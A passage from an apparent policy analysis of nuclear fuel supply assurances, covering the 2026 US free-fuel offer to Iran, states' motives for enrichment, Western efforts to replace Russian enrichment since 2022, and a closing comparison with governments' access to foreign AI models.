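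Case-by-case consent lets two governments sign an agreement even if they disagree about enrichment. It also keeps the supplier involved if the buyer later wants an enrichment plant. But South Korea waited ten years without approval, and a buyer cannot plan an industry around a commission that has no criteria or deadline. The supplier's control is also incomplete, because American consent rights generally cover only material and equipment supplied under the agreement and what the buyer produces with them. A state that enriched its own uranium in its own centrifuges might not need American permission. To have a say over that too, the supplier needs an agreement that covers all enrichment on the buyer's territory.

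Saying nothing about the buyer's enrichment plans is the quickest option, and it spares the buyer a public concession on a right that voters may care about. It may also be the best a supplier with strong competitors can get. American law requires a new 123 agreement to give the United States consent over the enrichment of material it supplies, but the agreement can leave open whether the buyer may enrich other material. The two governments then postpone that argument until the buyer announces a plant. By then the buyer has already spent money and political capital on the plant and will find it harder to back down.

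## Judging why a state refuses guaranteed fuel

On 26 February 2026, American negotiators offered Iran free nuclear fuel if it stopped enriching uranium. Iran refused, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked it. Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, took the refusal as proof that Iran wanted a weapon. But a state that did not believe the offer would also have refused it, so anyone judging Iran's motives needs other evidence.

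### The free-fuel offer

Neither government has published the terms, and American officials described them differently:

- Unnamed officials told reporters on 28 February that the offer was "free nuclear fuel forever", as Davenport (2026) reported in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*.

- Witkoff spoke of ten years without enrichment, for which "we would pay for the fuel", according to Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on ‘inalienable right’* (2026).

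- A day later he described free fuel "for a long period of time", in Fox News' *Trump’s special envoy to the Middle East explains how Iran negotiations fell* (2026).

- The White House described fuel, an end to sanctions and a joint civil programme in return for permanently dismantling Iran's enrichment plants, according to Iran International's *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes* (2026).

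A ten-year pause would have let Iran keep its engineers and perhaps some of its centrifuges, while permanent dismantlement would have left it indefinitely dependent on the American promise of fuel.

The free fuel that the United States offered Iran for a 10-year halt to uranium enrichment may not have been worth much. The Arms Control Association understood the offer as fuel for research reactors, and the research reactor in Tehran already had seven to eight years' supply. TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt* cites an earlier report that the offer covered power plants. At mid-2026 prices, the uranium and enrichment for the reactor at Bushehr would cost about $68 million a year, but Russia already supplies that fuel.

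Iran brought its own proposal to the same meeting. It would pause enrichment for several years, then resume it on a scale based on the reactors it planned to build. It would enrich to 20 percent at most, accept broad inspection and keep no stock of enriched gas. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi later said it would also dilute its 60 percent uranium. American officials objected that Iran wanted over seven times as much uranium as its medical work required and would have stayed within weeks of a bomb, according to The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026).

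The quantity of uranium alone does not support the second claim. If the medical work needs the 5 to 7 kg a year that the Tehran reactor uses, seven times as much is at most about 50 kg a year. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes at least 112 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which is more than two years' output even if Iran had kept it all as gas. The number of centrifuges would have mattered more, because they could also have enriched other uranium.

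Witkoff called the offer of free fuel a test of whether Iran's programme was peaceful. The Iranians replied that it was "an assault on our dignity". Witkoff concluded that they were interested only in "retaining enrichment for the purpose of weaponizing".

Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association answered that Iran had rejected every earlier demand for zero enrichment, so another rejection gave no new information. She also saw no sign that Witkoff had thought through how the United States would keep its promise. American fuel would require a 123 agreement, which Congress could block, and supplying a reactor in Iran would raise technical and liability problems. A ten-year promise would also have to last through at least two presidential elections.

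Making the fuel free may even have weakened the promise, because a government that gives fuel away saves money if it stops delivering, while a company that sells fuel loses income.

### How far the withdrawal of 2018 explains the refusal

President Trump, whose envoys made the offer, had withdrawn the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018 and then reimposed the sanctions lifted under it. Davenport notes that Iran was complying with the agreement when the United States withdrew. In June 2025 the United States also joined Israel's strikes on Iran while talks were under way.

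The 2018 withdrawal is good evidence about American promises to Iran in general, although it was not a fuel cutoff. A new president ended a bargain that Iran was keeping, and Iran could not make the United States return to it. Iran put pressure on the United States mainly by using its remaining centrifuges to enrich uranium to ever higher levels. If it had dismantled them in 2015, it would have had much less to bargain with after 2018. An Iranian negotiator who remembered this could have wanted to keep centrifuges in 2026 as insurance against broken promises about fuel, sanctions or attack.

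Iran was refusing to give up enrichment long before the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018. In January 2006 it chose to restart enrichment rather than discuss a joint venture in Russia, and from that year on it defied the Security Council's demands to stop. The withdrawal therefore strengthened an existing refusal but cannot have caused it.

Iran's response to the offer also differs a little from what distrust alone would produce. In 2009 Iran asked for "100 percent guarantees" of fuel for the Tehran reactor. In 2026, by the American accounts, it talked about rights and dignity instead of asking for better guarantees. Those accounts come from one side, and Davenport could not establish whether the negotiators discussed guarantees.

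### The dispute up to November 2026

The American demand changed several times. Three days before the attack, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Trump might accept "token" enrichment if Iran showed that the enrichment could not lead to a weapon. In March the United States sent Iran a 15-point plan that again ruled out any enrichment, according to Davenport's *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War* (2026). In April it asked for a 20-year halt, and Iran countered with a single-digit number of years, according to sources cited in Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say*.

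Iran was therefore willing to discuss pausing enrichment, which Witkoff left out when he described a flat refusal. But Iran would have given up little by pausing, because the strikes of June 2025 had already stopped enrichment and American intelligence had seen no sign that it had resumed.

A memorandum in June required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The deal did not last, and American officials accused Iran of breaking it in July by firing at commercial ships.

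The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo reported on 13 September that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had said the United States could supply Iran with fuel from outside if Iran gave up enrichment. Two weeks later Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said that negotiators had earlier "offered to sell them uranium" on terms like those of the United Arab Emirates, and that Iran had refused (Dominican Republic Post, *Mike Waltz*, 2026). Seven months after the talks, American officials were still giving two accounts of whether Iran would have paid for the fuel, which is a basic term of any supply assurance.

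Iran also changed its position on its existing uranium. In September it reportedly offered to dilute the highly enriched part and transfer it to a third party (Harisi, 2026, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*). By November its security chief was again ruling out any transfer abroad. An American official quoted in *Trump offers Iran economic relief for concrete nuclear concessions* (Ravid, 2026) said the two sides still disagreed on "who takes which steps first". The fuel swap had failed over the same problem.

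In early November, media reported that Qatar and Pakistan were proposing a 3.67 percent limit on Iranian enrichment, the level agreed in 2015. On 15 November, Iran's foreign ministry denied that it was discussing any nuclear details, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). On 21 November, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks had stalled over the uranium stockpile.

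### Five reasons to refuse

A state may turn down guaranteed fuel because it fears a cutoff, wants the option of building weapons, sees enrichment as a mark of status and sovereignty, has an industry or agency that depends on enrichment, or wants something to trade in negotiations. These motives should lead to different behaviour.

| Motive | Plant size | Secrecy | Timing | Stockpiles | Response to better guarantees |
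|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a cutoff | Close to what the reactors need | Little reason to hide it | Starts after a cutoff or threat of one | Several years of reactor fuel | Accepts, or asks for specific changes |
| Weapons option | Can be far too small for reactors | Hides at least some sites | Follows a rival's arms or a loss of protection | Uranium enriched beyond civilian needs | Refuses, or accepts only if it keeps the plant |
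| Status and sovereignty | Any size, if it works | Announces its successes | Follows gains by neighbours | No particular pattern | Refuses unless others face the same limits |
| Industry and bureaucracy | Grows with budgets, not demand | Depends on who runs it | Continues under new governments | Whatever the plant produces | Resists unless its staff get other work |
| Bargaining leverage | Large enough to worry others | Lets the other side see it | Expands when talks stall | Grows, but is for sale | Accepts if the price is high enough |

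None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a state that fears air strikes may bury a peaceful plant. When Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and negotiator, asked why Iran built underground, Araghchi said Iran did not want its sites bombed. Kushner replied that a country with nothing to hide need not worry. That was a weak answer, because an attacker acts on what it suspects, and Israel had already bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria.

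### Testing the motives on five states

Fear of a cutoff explains part of Iran's behaviour but not its stockpile. On 13 June 2025 Iran held 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to up to 5 percent, 184 kg enriched to up to 20 percent and 441 kg enriched to up to 60 percent. None of its reactors uses 60 percent fuel. The 441 kg contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for 11 batches of weapons uranium with 22.5 kg of uranium-235 each, if little is lost in further enrichment. According to Witkoff, the Iranian negotiators themselves mentioned 11 bombs.

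Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium could serve as a weapons option or as bargaining leverage. Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent where inspectors could measure it and later offered to dilute it, as a government seeking concessions would. But American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had run an organised weapons programme until 2003, and the IAEA reached a similar view in 2015. Iran hid most of that earlier work, so leverage alone cannot explain it. American agencies still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran was therefore probably keeping a weapons option, and its well-founded distrust of suppliers was not the only reason it wanted centrifuges.

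Brazil fits the industrial explanation better. Its interest in centrifuges began two decades before the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders and has outlasted military rule, and no supplier would have guaranteed fuel for the navy's submarines. A government that mainly feared a cutoff would have bought a stockpile before paying for a plant as costly as Resende. The programme's early secrecy suggests that Brazil wanted the option of building weapons, but it kept adding centrifuges after opening its plants to inspectors, so its interest in them did not depend on secrecy.

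India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even to restore Tarapur's fuel, because it wanted to keep some plants closed to inspectors and objected to a treaty that favoured five states. A better fuel guarantee would not have changed that decision. Fear of a cutoff did lead India to seek several suppliers and a lifetime fuel reserve.

Japan had good civilian reasons to enrich uranium, because it had many reactors and both the United States and Canada had proved unreliable suppliers in the 1970s. It enriches openly and under inspection. But Japan has also signalled that it could begin making a weapon if a North Korean missile landed on its soil, according to NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of research by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. An enrichment plant built for reactor fuel gives a state the option of making weapons even if it never sought that option,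 so the plant's size and openness cannot rule out a weapons motive.

South Korea is the hardest to classify because it has no enrichment plant. A plant for all its reactors would need about 3.6 million SWU a year, a reasonable commercial size. An American ban on Russian enriched uranium from 2028 has also led several countries to consider enriching at home, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. But South Korean newspapers compare their country's treatment with Saudi Arabia's, which suggests that status matters too. South Korean scientists also secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The country may also want leverage. War on the Rocks describes how American allies raise the prospect of nuclear weapons hoping that Washington will strengthen its commitment to defend them. The size of any plant South Korea proposes, and whether it would accept foreign ownership or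 a limit on stocks, would be better evidence of its motives than its present demands.

### States that do not complain

About seventeen countries have run power reactors on uranium enriched abroad without building their own enrichment plants. They buy from much the same companies as Iran and Brazil, and no law protects them if a supplier state changes its policy. Dependence on foreign fuel is therefore not enough to make a state enrich uranium itself.

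The distrustful states may still have been right, because a politically isolated buyer faces a higher risk of losing its supply than most. Even after Russia, its main fuel supplier, invaded, Ukraine could buy from Western companies instead of enriching its own uranium, but it had the support of their governments and Iran did not. To judge whether distrust is driving a refusal, a supplier should therefore compare the state with similarly isolated states, of which there are very few.

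### What researchers have counted

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compiled the main dataset on nuclear latency, the capacity to build nuclear weapons. They began with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor and looked for every enrichment or reprocessing plant whose construction began between 1939 and 2012. They needed at least two independent sources to include a plant. To rule a country out, they wanted five sources indicating that it had never tried to build one.

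The original data cover 241 plants in 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons. (A later version, documented in *nl_1.2_df*, lists 253 plants.) Twenty-one of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret, and 22 had a plant with a military purpose. Those 22 must include all ten countries that built weapons, so 12 of the 21 countries that never built weapons, or 57 percent, also had a military plant.

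The 57 percent figure does not measure the chance that an unarmed state with a plant wants a weapons option. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted a plant as military if the armed forces helped to build or run it, so naval centrifuges like Brazil's would count even if the navy wanted only submarine fuel. They counted Japan's plants as civilian but accepted that Japan may have built them partly to keep a weapons option open. The data also combine enrichment and reprocessing plants and include laboratory plants, which make up 40 percent of the total.

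Building a plant in secret looks like a stronger sign that a state wants a weapon. Fuhrmann and Tkach judge that every state that did so arguably had a weapons programme, though they add that researchers still dispute how much some of these states wanted a bomb. This evidence is somewhat circular, because researchers often infer that a programme was military partly from its secrecy.

Fuhrmann and Tkach also tested whether having a plant protects a state from military disputes. For every pair of states in each year from 1945 to 2000, they estimated the chance that each would start a dispute with the other, using a probit regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. A state with a working plant but no nuclear weapons was nearly 40 percent less likely to be a target. The result held after they accounted for active weapons programmes, but they called it preliminary and did not claim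 that the plants caused the difference.

If the effect is real, a government could want enrichment for protection without deciding to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach cite work by Volpe that similarly argues that the capability gives states political leverage. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, by Fuhrmann, names Argentina, Iran, Germany, Spain and Taiwan among the countries that have used their ability to build weapons for protection or leverage. ElBaradei said in 2004 that a smart state would develop only the capability, "and that is the best deterrence".

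Others doubt that the capability alone deters attack. Mehta and Whitlark point to research suggesting that a state needs at least a weapon it can deliver to deter attack, and that seeking the capability invites sanctions and preventive strikes. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit that view, but one country's experience cannot disprove an average across many. Fuhrmann's later study of 20 cases suggests that much depends on restraint, since states with limited programmes tended to gain diplomatically.

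Other governments' reactions also depend on what they can see. In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) used data on diplomatic events and found that openly known laboratory-scale plants were significantly correlated with American offers of cooperation. They argue that latency matters because it leaves others unsure of the owner's intentions.

These studies show more about which states build plants, and what happens to those states afterwards, than about why they build them. A plant's effects don't establish the motive for building it, since a state may build one for fuel and only later find that it impresses its neighbours. Fuhrmann and Tkach recorded each plant's dates, size, technology, military use, secrecy, safeguards, foreign help and ownership, but not whether a supplier had cut off the owner's fuel. Adding that would let researchers test directly whether states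 start plants more often in the years after a cutoff than after a rival's military build-up. The answer would still be uncertain, because the data cover only 31 countries and cutoffs are rare.

Levite (2019) recommends considering other explanations for apparent weapons activity and looking for good primary evidence. In Brazil's case, such evidence from archives overturned the old belief that the country had turned to West Germany because the United States stopped taking fuel orders in 1974. Counting nuclear plants could not have shown that this belief was wrong.

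### Why one refusal reveals so little

Suppose that an analyst thinks a state is equally likely to want a weapons option or merely to distrust the supplier. How far a refusal should change that view depends on how likely each kind of state was to refuse:

new odds = old odds × (chance that an option-seeker refuses / chance that a distrustful state refuses)

A vague promise from a government with a poor record would put off both a state that wants a weapons option and one that only distrusts the supplier. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and the first kind of state refuses 95 percent of the time and the second 85 percent. A refusal then raises the probability that the state wants a weapons option only from 50 to 53 percent. These numbers are assumptions, but refusal rates close to these give a similar result. Witkoff's inference from Iran's refusal works only if a peaceful Iran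 would very probably have accepted, which is hard to believe after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018.

A better offer would make a refusal more informative. If the distrustful state refuses it 30 percent of the time and the option-seeker 90 percent, a refusal raises the probability that the state is an option-seeker from 50 to 75 percent. Even with the weak offer, acceptance would lower that probability to 25 percent, though a state with a hidden plant could accept and keep enriching.

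A government rarely has a single motive. Its navy may want submarine fuel, its energy ministry may fear a cutoff and its president may want a success to announce, and all three can support the same enrichment plant. Those who want a weapons option also need a civilian reason for the plant, and a real cutoff gives them one. A good guarantee can therefore weaken the coalition behind enrichment even if it does not satisfy every member.

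A supplier can learn more by changing the terms one at a time:

- It could deliver ten years of finished fuel before the plant closes. For one reactor the uranium and enrichment would cost about $680 million, plus conversion and fabrication. A state that mainly fears a cutoff should find this attractive, and fuel assemblies are harder to misuse than gas.

- It could apply the same limits to the state's neighbours, or acknowledge a right to enrich that the state agrees not to use. Either would answer an objection based on status.

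- It could pay for other work for the centrifuge engineers, such as making fuel assemblies or medical isotopes.

- It could offer more relief from sanctions and leave the fuel terms alone. If the state then accepts, it was probably bargaining.

A state that refuses all of these and holds uranium it has no civilian use for very likely wants a weapons option. The United States attacked Iran two days after the free-fuel offer, before trying any of these in a form Iran had reason to trust. The attack also made later refusals harder to interpret, because a government that had wanted only secure fuel in February would have had a much stronger reason to want a weapon by March.

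## Replacing a dominant supplier, as Russia's customers have tried to do since 2022

Russia had about 44 percent of the world's enrichment capacity when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The year before, American utilities had bought more enrichment from Russia than from any other country, including their own. Russia cut off gas to several European countries but did not cut off its Western nuclear customers. Those customers decided to stop buying from Russia, but many are still buying from it nearly five years after the invasion.

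Russia supplied 28 percent of the enrichment that American utilities bought in 2021, 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025, according to the EIA. Its share in the European Union fell from roughly 30 percent in 2021 to 22.6 percent in 2025 (the 2025 figure is from the Euratom Supply Agency's *Market observatory*). Rosatom still provides roughly 40 percent of enrichment services worldwide, according to the environmental group Bellona's *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*. This measure differs slightly from capacity, so it does not prove that Russia's position has weakened.

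Some of these purchases went into storage. EU utilities bought 12.1 million SWU in 2025, but the fuel they loaded had taken only 9.1 million to make. The 3.0 million difference exceeded the 2.7 million they bought from Russia. As a group, they could have refuelled their reactors that year without buying any Russian enrichment, provided each reactor could get assemblies that fitted. Their uranium stocks covered more than three reloads on average, and every utility had enough for at least one.

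American utilities ended 2025 with enough enriched uranium for about 15 months of refuelling. If they lost only their Russian supply, a quarter of the total, that stock could fill the gap for nearly five years, though any uranium already committed to fuel factories would shorten that time.

### Why fuel assemblies were harder to replace

Enriched uranium is interchangeable, but Russian-designed reactors, known as VVERs, need hexagonal fuel assemblies. For a long time, Russia was almost the only country that made them. Most EU utilities can choose between at least two fabricators, but the Euratom Supply Agency considers the reliance of VVERs on a single design and supplier a significant vulnerability.

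The EU has 19 Russian-designed VVER reactors, according to *EU does not want to give up Russian nuclear technology*, Lenta.ua's summary of a Financial Times report. Four are VVER-1000s, in Bulgaria and the Czech Republic. The other 15, in the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia, are smaller VVER-440s, which use a different fuel assembly. A new supplier therefore needs two fuel designs to serve all 19, and each country's regulator has to approve the fuel.

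World Nuclear News reports that by the end of 2025 every EU operator of a VVER had a contract for non-Russian fuel. This is progress, but the contracted fuel is not necessarily ready to use. An assembly typically spends several years in the core, so it takes years to learn how a new design holds up over its full life.

Conversion has been slower to change. Russia's share of EU conversion was 25.5 percent in 2023 and 22.4 percent in 2024, according to vaee's *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*. It rose to 24.4 percent in 2025. Orano, America's ConverDyn and Canada's Cameco did most of the rest in similar shares, so replacing Russia would mean buying about a third more from those three.

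### Two bans with exceptions

U.S. President Joe Biden signed the *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act* on 13 May 2024. It bans imports of Russian low-enriched uranium from August 2024 until the end of 2040. The energy secretary may waive the ban if a reactor or an American nuclear company has no other viable source, or if the import is in the national interest. All waivers must end by 1 January 2028.

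The Act also limits imports under waivers, from 477 tonnes in 2024 to 459 tonnes in 2027. At 4.5 percent enrichment, the 2025 limit of 470 tonnes equals about 3.2 million SWU. American utilities bought 3.3 million SWU from Russia that year, so waivers could cover almost the whole trade. In effect, Congress gave the industry more than three and a half years' notice, compared with the 18 months allowed for new applications under the 1978 Act that stopped Tarapur's fuel.

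Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting uranium exports to the United States and under contracts with companies registered there, unless the Russian export control service issued a one-off licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia places 'tit-for-tat' ban on US uranium exports*. Russia first set the restriction to expire at the end of 2025, then extended it to the end of 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *Russia*.

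An American importer now needed permission from both the American and Russian governments. Centrus, which resells Russian enrichment while it builds its own plant, obtained American waivers for its committed deliveries in 2026 and 2027, according to Centrus Energy's *Centrus Reports Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). Those waivers did not guarantee delivery, because its Russian supplier, Tenex, had lost its general export licence. Like India at Tarapur, Centrus had a valid contract but could not be certain of the next licence.

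Russia went on issuing export licences. The Polish research institute OSW argued in *Russia continues to export uranium to the United States* (2025) that Moscow valued its reputation as a reliable supplier because that reputation helps it sell reactors, which tie the buyer to Russia for decades. This explanation is plausible, and such a motive gives buyers some protection, but only while Russia expects to gain more from selling reactors than from a cutoff. OSW also found that Russia was using the uranium trade as an inducement in its talks with Washington.

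China may have provided a way around the ban. It sold no enriched uranium to the United States from 2020 to 2022, then sold large amounts in 2023 and 2024 while importing record quantities from Russia. The Act bars uranium swapped for Russian material to evade the ban, but such a swap would be hard to prove if China used the Russian uranium at home and exported its own. The Biden administration opened an investigation in 2024.

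### The European Union's missing proposal

In May 2025 the European Commission said it would propose a phase-out of Russian nuclear fuel. It had not done so by August 2026, according to Abnett and Crellin's Reuters article *EU's uncertain stance on Russian nuclear fuel holds back investments*. EU officials expected Slovakia, Hungary and France to oppose a ban. Slovakia and Hungary run Russian-designed VVER reactors. France has Orano's enrichment plant but still got 39 percent of its imported enriched uranium from Russia in 2025, probably in part because its utility EDF has used a Russian plant to prepare reprocessed uranium for reuse.

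Opponents of a ban can fairly argue that it would hurt Russia little. EU countries paid Russia €22 billion for energy in 2024, of which only about €700 million was for nuclear fuel. Supporters care more about Russia's leverage than its revenue, since a government that can stop a country's reactors has influence over that country even if the fuel bill is small.

A few months of trade figures are a poor guide to whether the EU is replacing Russia as a supplier. EU imports of Russian enriched uranium rose from €20.7 million in the first four months of 2025 to €163.5 million in the same period of 2026, which Russian state media presented as proof of dependence. But S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026) quotes an analyst who found that April accounted for 55 percent of the 2026 total and France for 86 percent of April's imports, so French imports in that one month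 made up almost half of the four-month total.

In November 2026 the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, ruled out a return to Russian energy whatever the outcome of American-led peace talks, according to Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks* (2026). In early December, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, a Commission spokeswoman would say only that work on the nuclear measures was continuing. Britain, outside the EU, had banned most Russian uranium imports in May.

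The delay has also affected investment. Boris Schucht, who runs Urenco, told Reuters that expanding further in the EU would make no sense if Russia redirected its former American exports there. Russia can enrich more than 27 million SWU a year, and a company that builds a plant to replace Russian supplies could lose its customers if those supplies returned. Enrichers therefore want governments to assure them that the market will not be reopened to Russia once the new plants are running.

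### How Ukraine changed its fuel

Ukraine had spent years testing fuel from the American company Westinghouse before the 2022 invasion. Under a programme that the United States began funding in 2000, Westinghouse designed assemblies for the VVER-1000 reactor. Operators at the South Ukraine plant loaded the first six in 2005. Larger batches followed, but in 2012 the operators found damaged assemblies, and further loading stopped while Westinghouse strengthened the design. Loading resumed in 2015, the year after Russia seized Crimea. In 2018 a reactor at the plant began running entirely on Westinghouse fuel.

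Qualification therefore took 13 years from the first test assemblies to a full core, or 18 from the start of the programme. The full cost is hard to establish, because American public money paid for much of the early work and the price of the fuel does not show what Westinghouse spent on the redesign. Developing fuel for Ukraine's two VVER-440s took less time. Energoatom ordered it in 2020 and loaded it in 2023, helped by an earlier Western design used in Finland. Other VVER-440 operators can now build on that work.

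Ukraine had done most of this by 2022, so it could stop buying Russian fuel once the war began. If it had started testing an alternative only after the invasion, its stocks would probably have run out before a new VVER-1000 fuel design was ready.

The new supply chain is not fully diversified either. Cameco supplies uranium until 2035, and Urenco enriches it under a contract for the same period, with an option to extend to 2043. But Ukraine has still depended on a single fabricator, though now a friendly one instead of a hostile one. World Nuclear News' *UK to guarantee enriched uranium supplies to Ukraine* (2026) reports that Westinghouse's Swedish factory has been Energoatom's only source of finished assemblies.

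Energoatom also needed credit. In 2024 it borrowed €181 million from Deutsche Bank and Barclays under a British government guarantee. The British-guaranteed loan of June 2026, for £210 million ($282 million), is meant to pay for two more years of enriched uranium. Ukraine still controls nine reactors, with a combined capacity of about 7,800 megawatts. Two years of enrichment for them would cost around $230 million at the average price American utilities paid in 2025, or $420 million at the mid-2026 spot price, excluding the uranium itself. The loan is therefore large enough to pay for most of the enrichment.

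The guarantee also gives Britain a financial reason to keep supplying the fuel. If it stopped Urenco's exports and Energoatom could not earn enough to repay the banks, the British government would have to pay them. Iran's loan to France had instead put the buyer's money at risk. A buyer with little money should prefer credit backed by the supplier state to a discount, because a supplier that has only given a discount loses nothing by stopping deliveries.

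### New plants and higher prices

Western enrichers have responded with the largest expansion in decades.

| Company and site | Planned addition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco, New Mexico | 700,000 SWU a year | Early 2027 |
| Urenco, all four countries | 2.5 million SWU a year, including New Mexico | In stages from 2025 |
| Orano, Tricastin | 2.5 million SWU a year | From 2028 |
| Centrus, Ohio | Both ordinary and higher-enriched fuel | First capacity in 2029 |

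Urenco's *Full year 2024 audited financial results* (2025) listed plans for 1.8 million SWU of new enrichment capacity. The company raised that figure a year later, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels*. It also intends to enlarge its New Mexico plant by about half, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE contract boosts Centrus's HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion*.

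American and EU utilities bought about 6.0 million SWU from Russia in 2025. Urenco's current programme and Orano's would add 5.0 million SWU of annual capacity, and Urenco's plan for 4.6 million by 2036 would raise the total to 7.1 million. The larger total would exceed those purchases, but much of the new capacity will arrive after the American waivers end in January 2028. The 700,000 SWU due in New Mexico by then would replace about a fifth of what the United States bought from Russia. Stocks and European plants would have to cover most of the rest.

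American public money is paying for part of the effort to replace Russian supply. The import ban released $2.72 billion for domestic enrichment, according to the law firm Orrick's *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act Unlocks $2.72 Billion for U.S. Uranium Market* (2024). Centrus has a $900 million award, and in October 2026 it shipped the first new centrifuge for its expansion, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026). Orano and the start-up General Matter also won $900 million each.

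The spot price of enrichment rose from $157 per SWU at the end of 2023 to $193 a year later, and was near that level in mid-2026. Long-term contracts have so far shielded utilities from most of this increase. The average price that American utilities paid rose only 9 percent between 2021 and 2025, from $99.54 to $108.70. As those contracts expire, a utility whose price rose from $109 to $200 would pay about $12.5 million more a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. That is $1.60 per megawatt-hour, or 2 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour. Utilities in rich countries can afford to stop buying from Russia even at prices high enough to justify building new enrichment plants.

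### The shortage of fuel above 5 percent

Many advanced reactor designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Before the invasion, Russia was the only country selling it commercially, so developers of these reactors could not switch to another enricher as ordinary utilities could.

Centrus has made HALEU for the American government since late 2023. In November 2026 it reported that it had begun producing some for commercial use (Hupp, 2026, *What Centrus Energy (LEU) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). With a £196 million government grant, Urenco is designing a plant at Capenhurst in England that could make up to 27 tonnes a year. Construction should begin in 2028 and production in the early 2030s. By November 2026 Urenco had signed three supply agreements. Until such plants are running, anyone who orders a HALEU reactor risks having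 no fuel for it.

HALEU also makes a supply assurance harder to design. At just under 20 percent enrichment, 27 tonnes of HALEU would contain enough uranium-235 for more than 200 of the 25 kg batches of weapons uranium used as a measure earlier, and most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade would already be done. A supplier would therefore have more reason to refuse a doubtful customer or limit that customer's stocks. The fuel reserves in Kazakhstan and Russia hold no HALEU. A recipient state with HALEU reactors would have a civilian reason to enrich to 20 percent at home, as Iran did when its research reactor ran short of fuel. A government that exports such reactors should arrange the fuel supply before it sells them.

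### Diversifying abroad or building at home

The break with Russia can support either side of the argument over supply assurances. Optimists can point out that customers found other suppliers without any new country having to enrich uranium. The enrichment plants now under construction are in countries that already had such plants, and even Ukraine did not try to build one. Finland, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria are also turning to foreign fuel fabricators. South Korea's nuclear utility has signed an agreement to consider investing in Centrus's American enrichment plant, though its government still wants the right to enrich at home.

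Sceptics can answer that the United States acted much as Brazil had. It stopped trusting a foreign supplier and spent public money on enrichment at home, although European companies were willing to supply more. Part of Centrus's expansion is for national security needs, so its motives, like Brazil's, were mixed.

The optimists explain the buyers' behaviour better. Ukraine could do without its own fuel plant because it had tested replacement fuel early, its allies owned the alternative suppliers, and one ally guaranteed its loans. Most EU utilities had several years of fuel in stock. An isolated state could also test fuel early and build up stocks, but it would have no allies to supply it or guarantee its loans.

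But the sceptics are right that when the United States asks Saudi Arabia or South Korea to rely on the market, it is asking them to accept a kind of dependence that it no longer accepts in its own dealings with Russia. It can reply that it is a more reliable supplier than Russia and that its own plants create no new weapons risk. Neither answer does much to reassure a buyer that remembers Tarapur or the closed order book of 1974. A supplier state in this position would be more convincing if it reserved part of its new capacity for foreign customers under long contracts, with export licences issued in advance.

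## Judging a promise of access to AI by the same questions

Advanced AI models usually run on computers that their developer or a cloud company controls, and people use them over the internet. A government that builds its services around a foreign model therefore depends on a supplier, much as a state that imports reactor fuel does. In 2026 governments began to bargain over this access, and in June the United States cut foreign users off from two leading models for 18 days.

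### What suppliers have offered

A recipient state might want remote use of a model, the chips and data centres to run or train one, or a share of the income that AI produces. The firmest offer so far has been remote use. In 2026 the American company Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Such models can find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that allies wanted Mythos for their own defence and that the US government decided which of them got it.

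Other offers are less definite. In June, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models but signed no agreement (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). At about the same time, China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation, and China promoted free AI for developing countries (Stan, *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates*, 2026).

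The agreements that governments did sign or announce in late 2026 deal with other matters, and none is reported to give a state a right to use a model:

- In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

- In November the United States and nine partners signed the Pax Silica declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. (EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* counts eight partners.)

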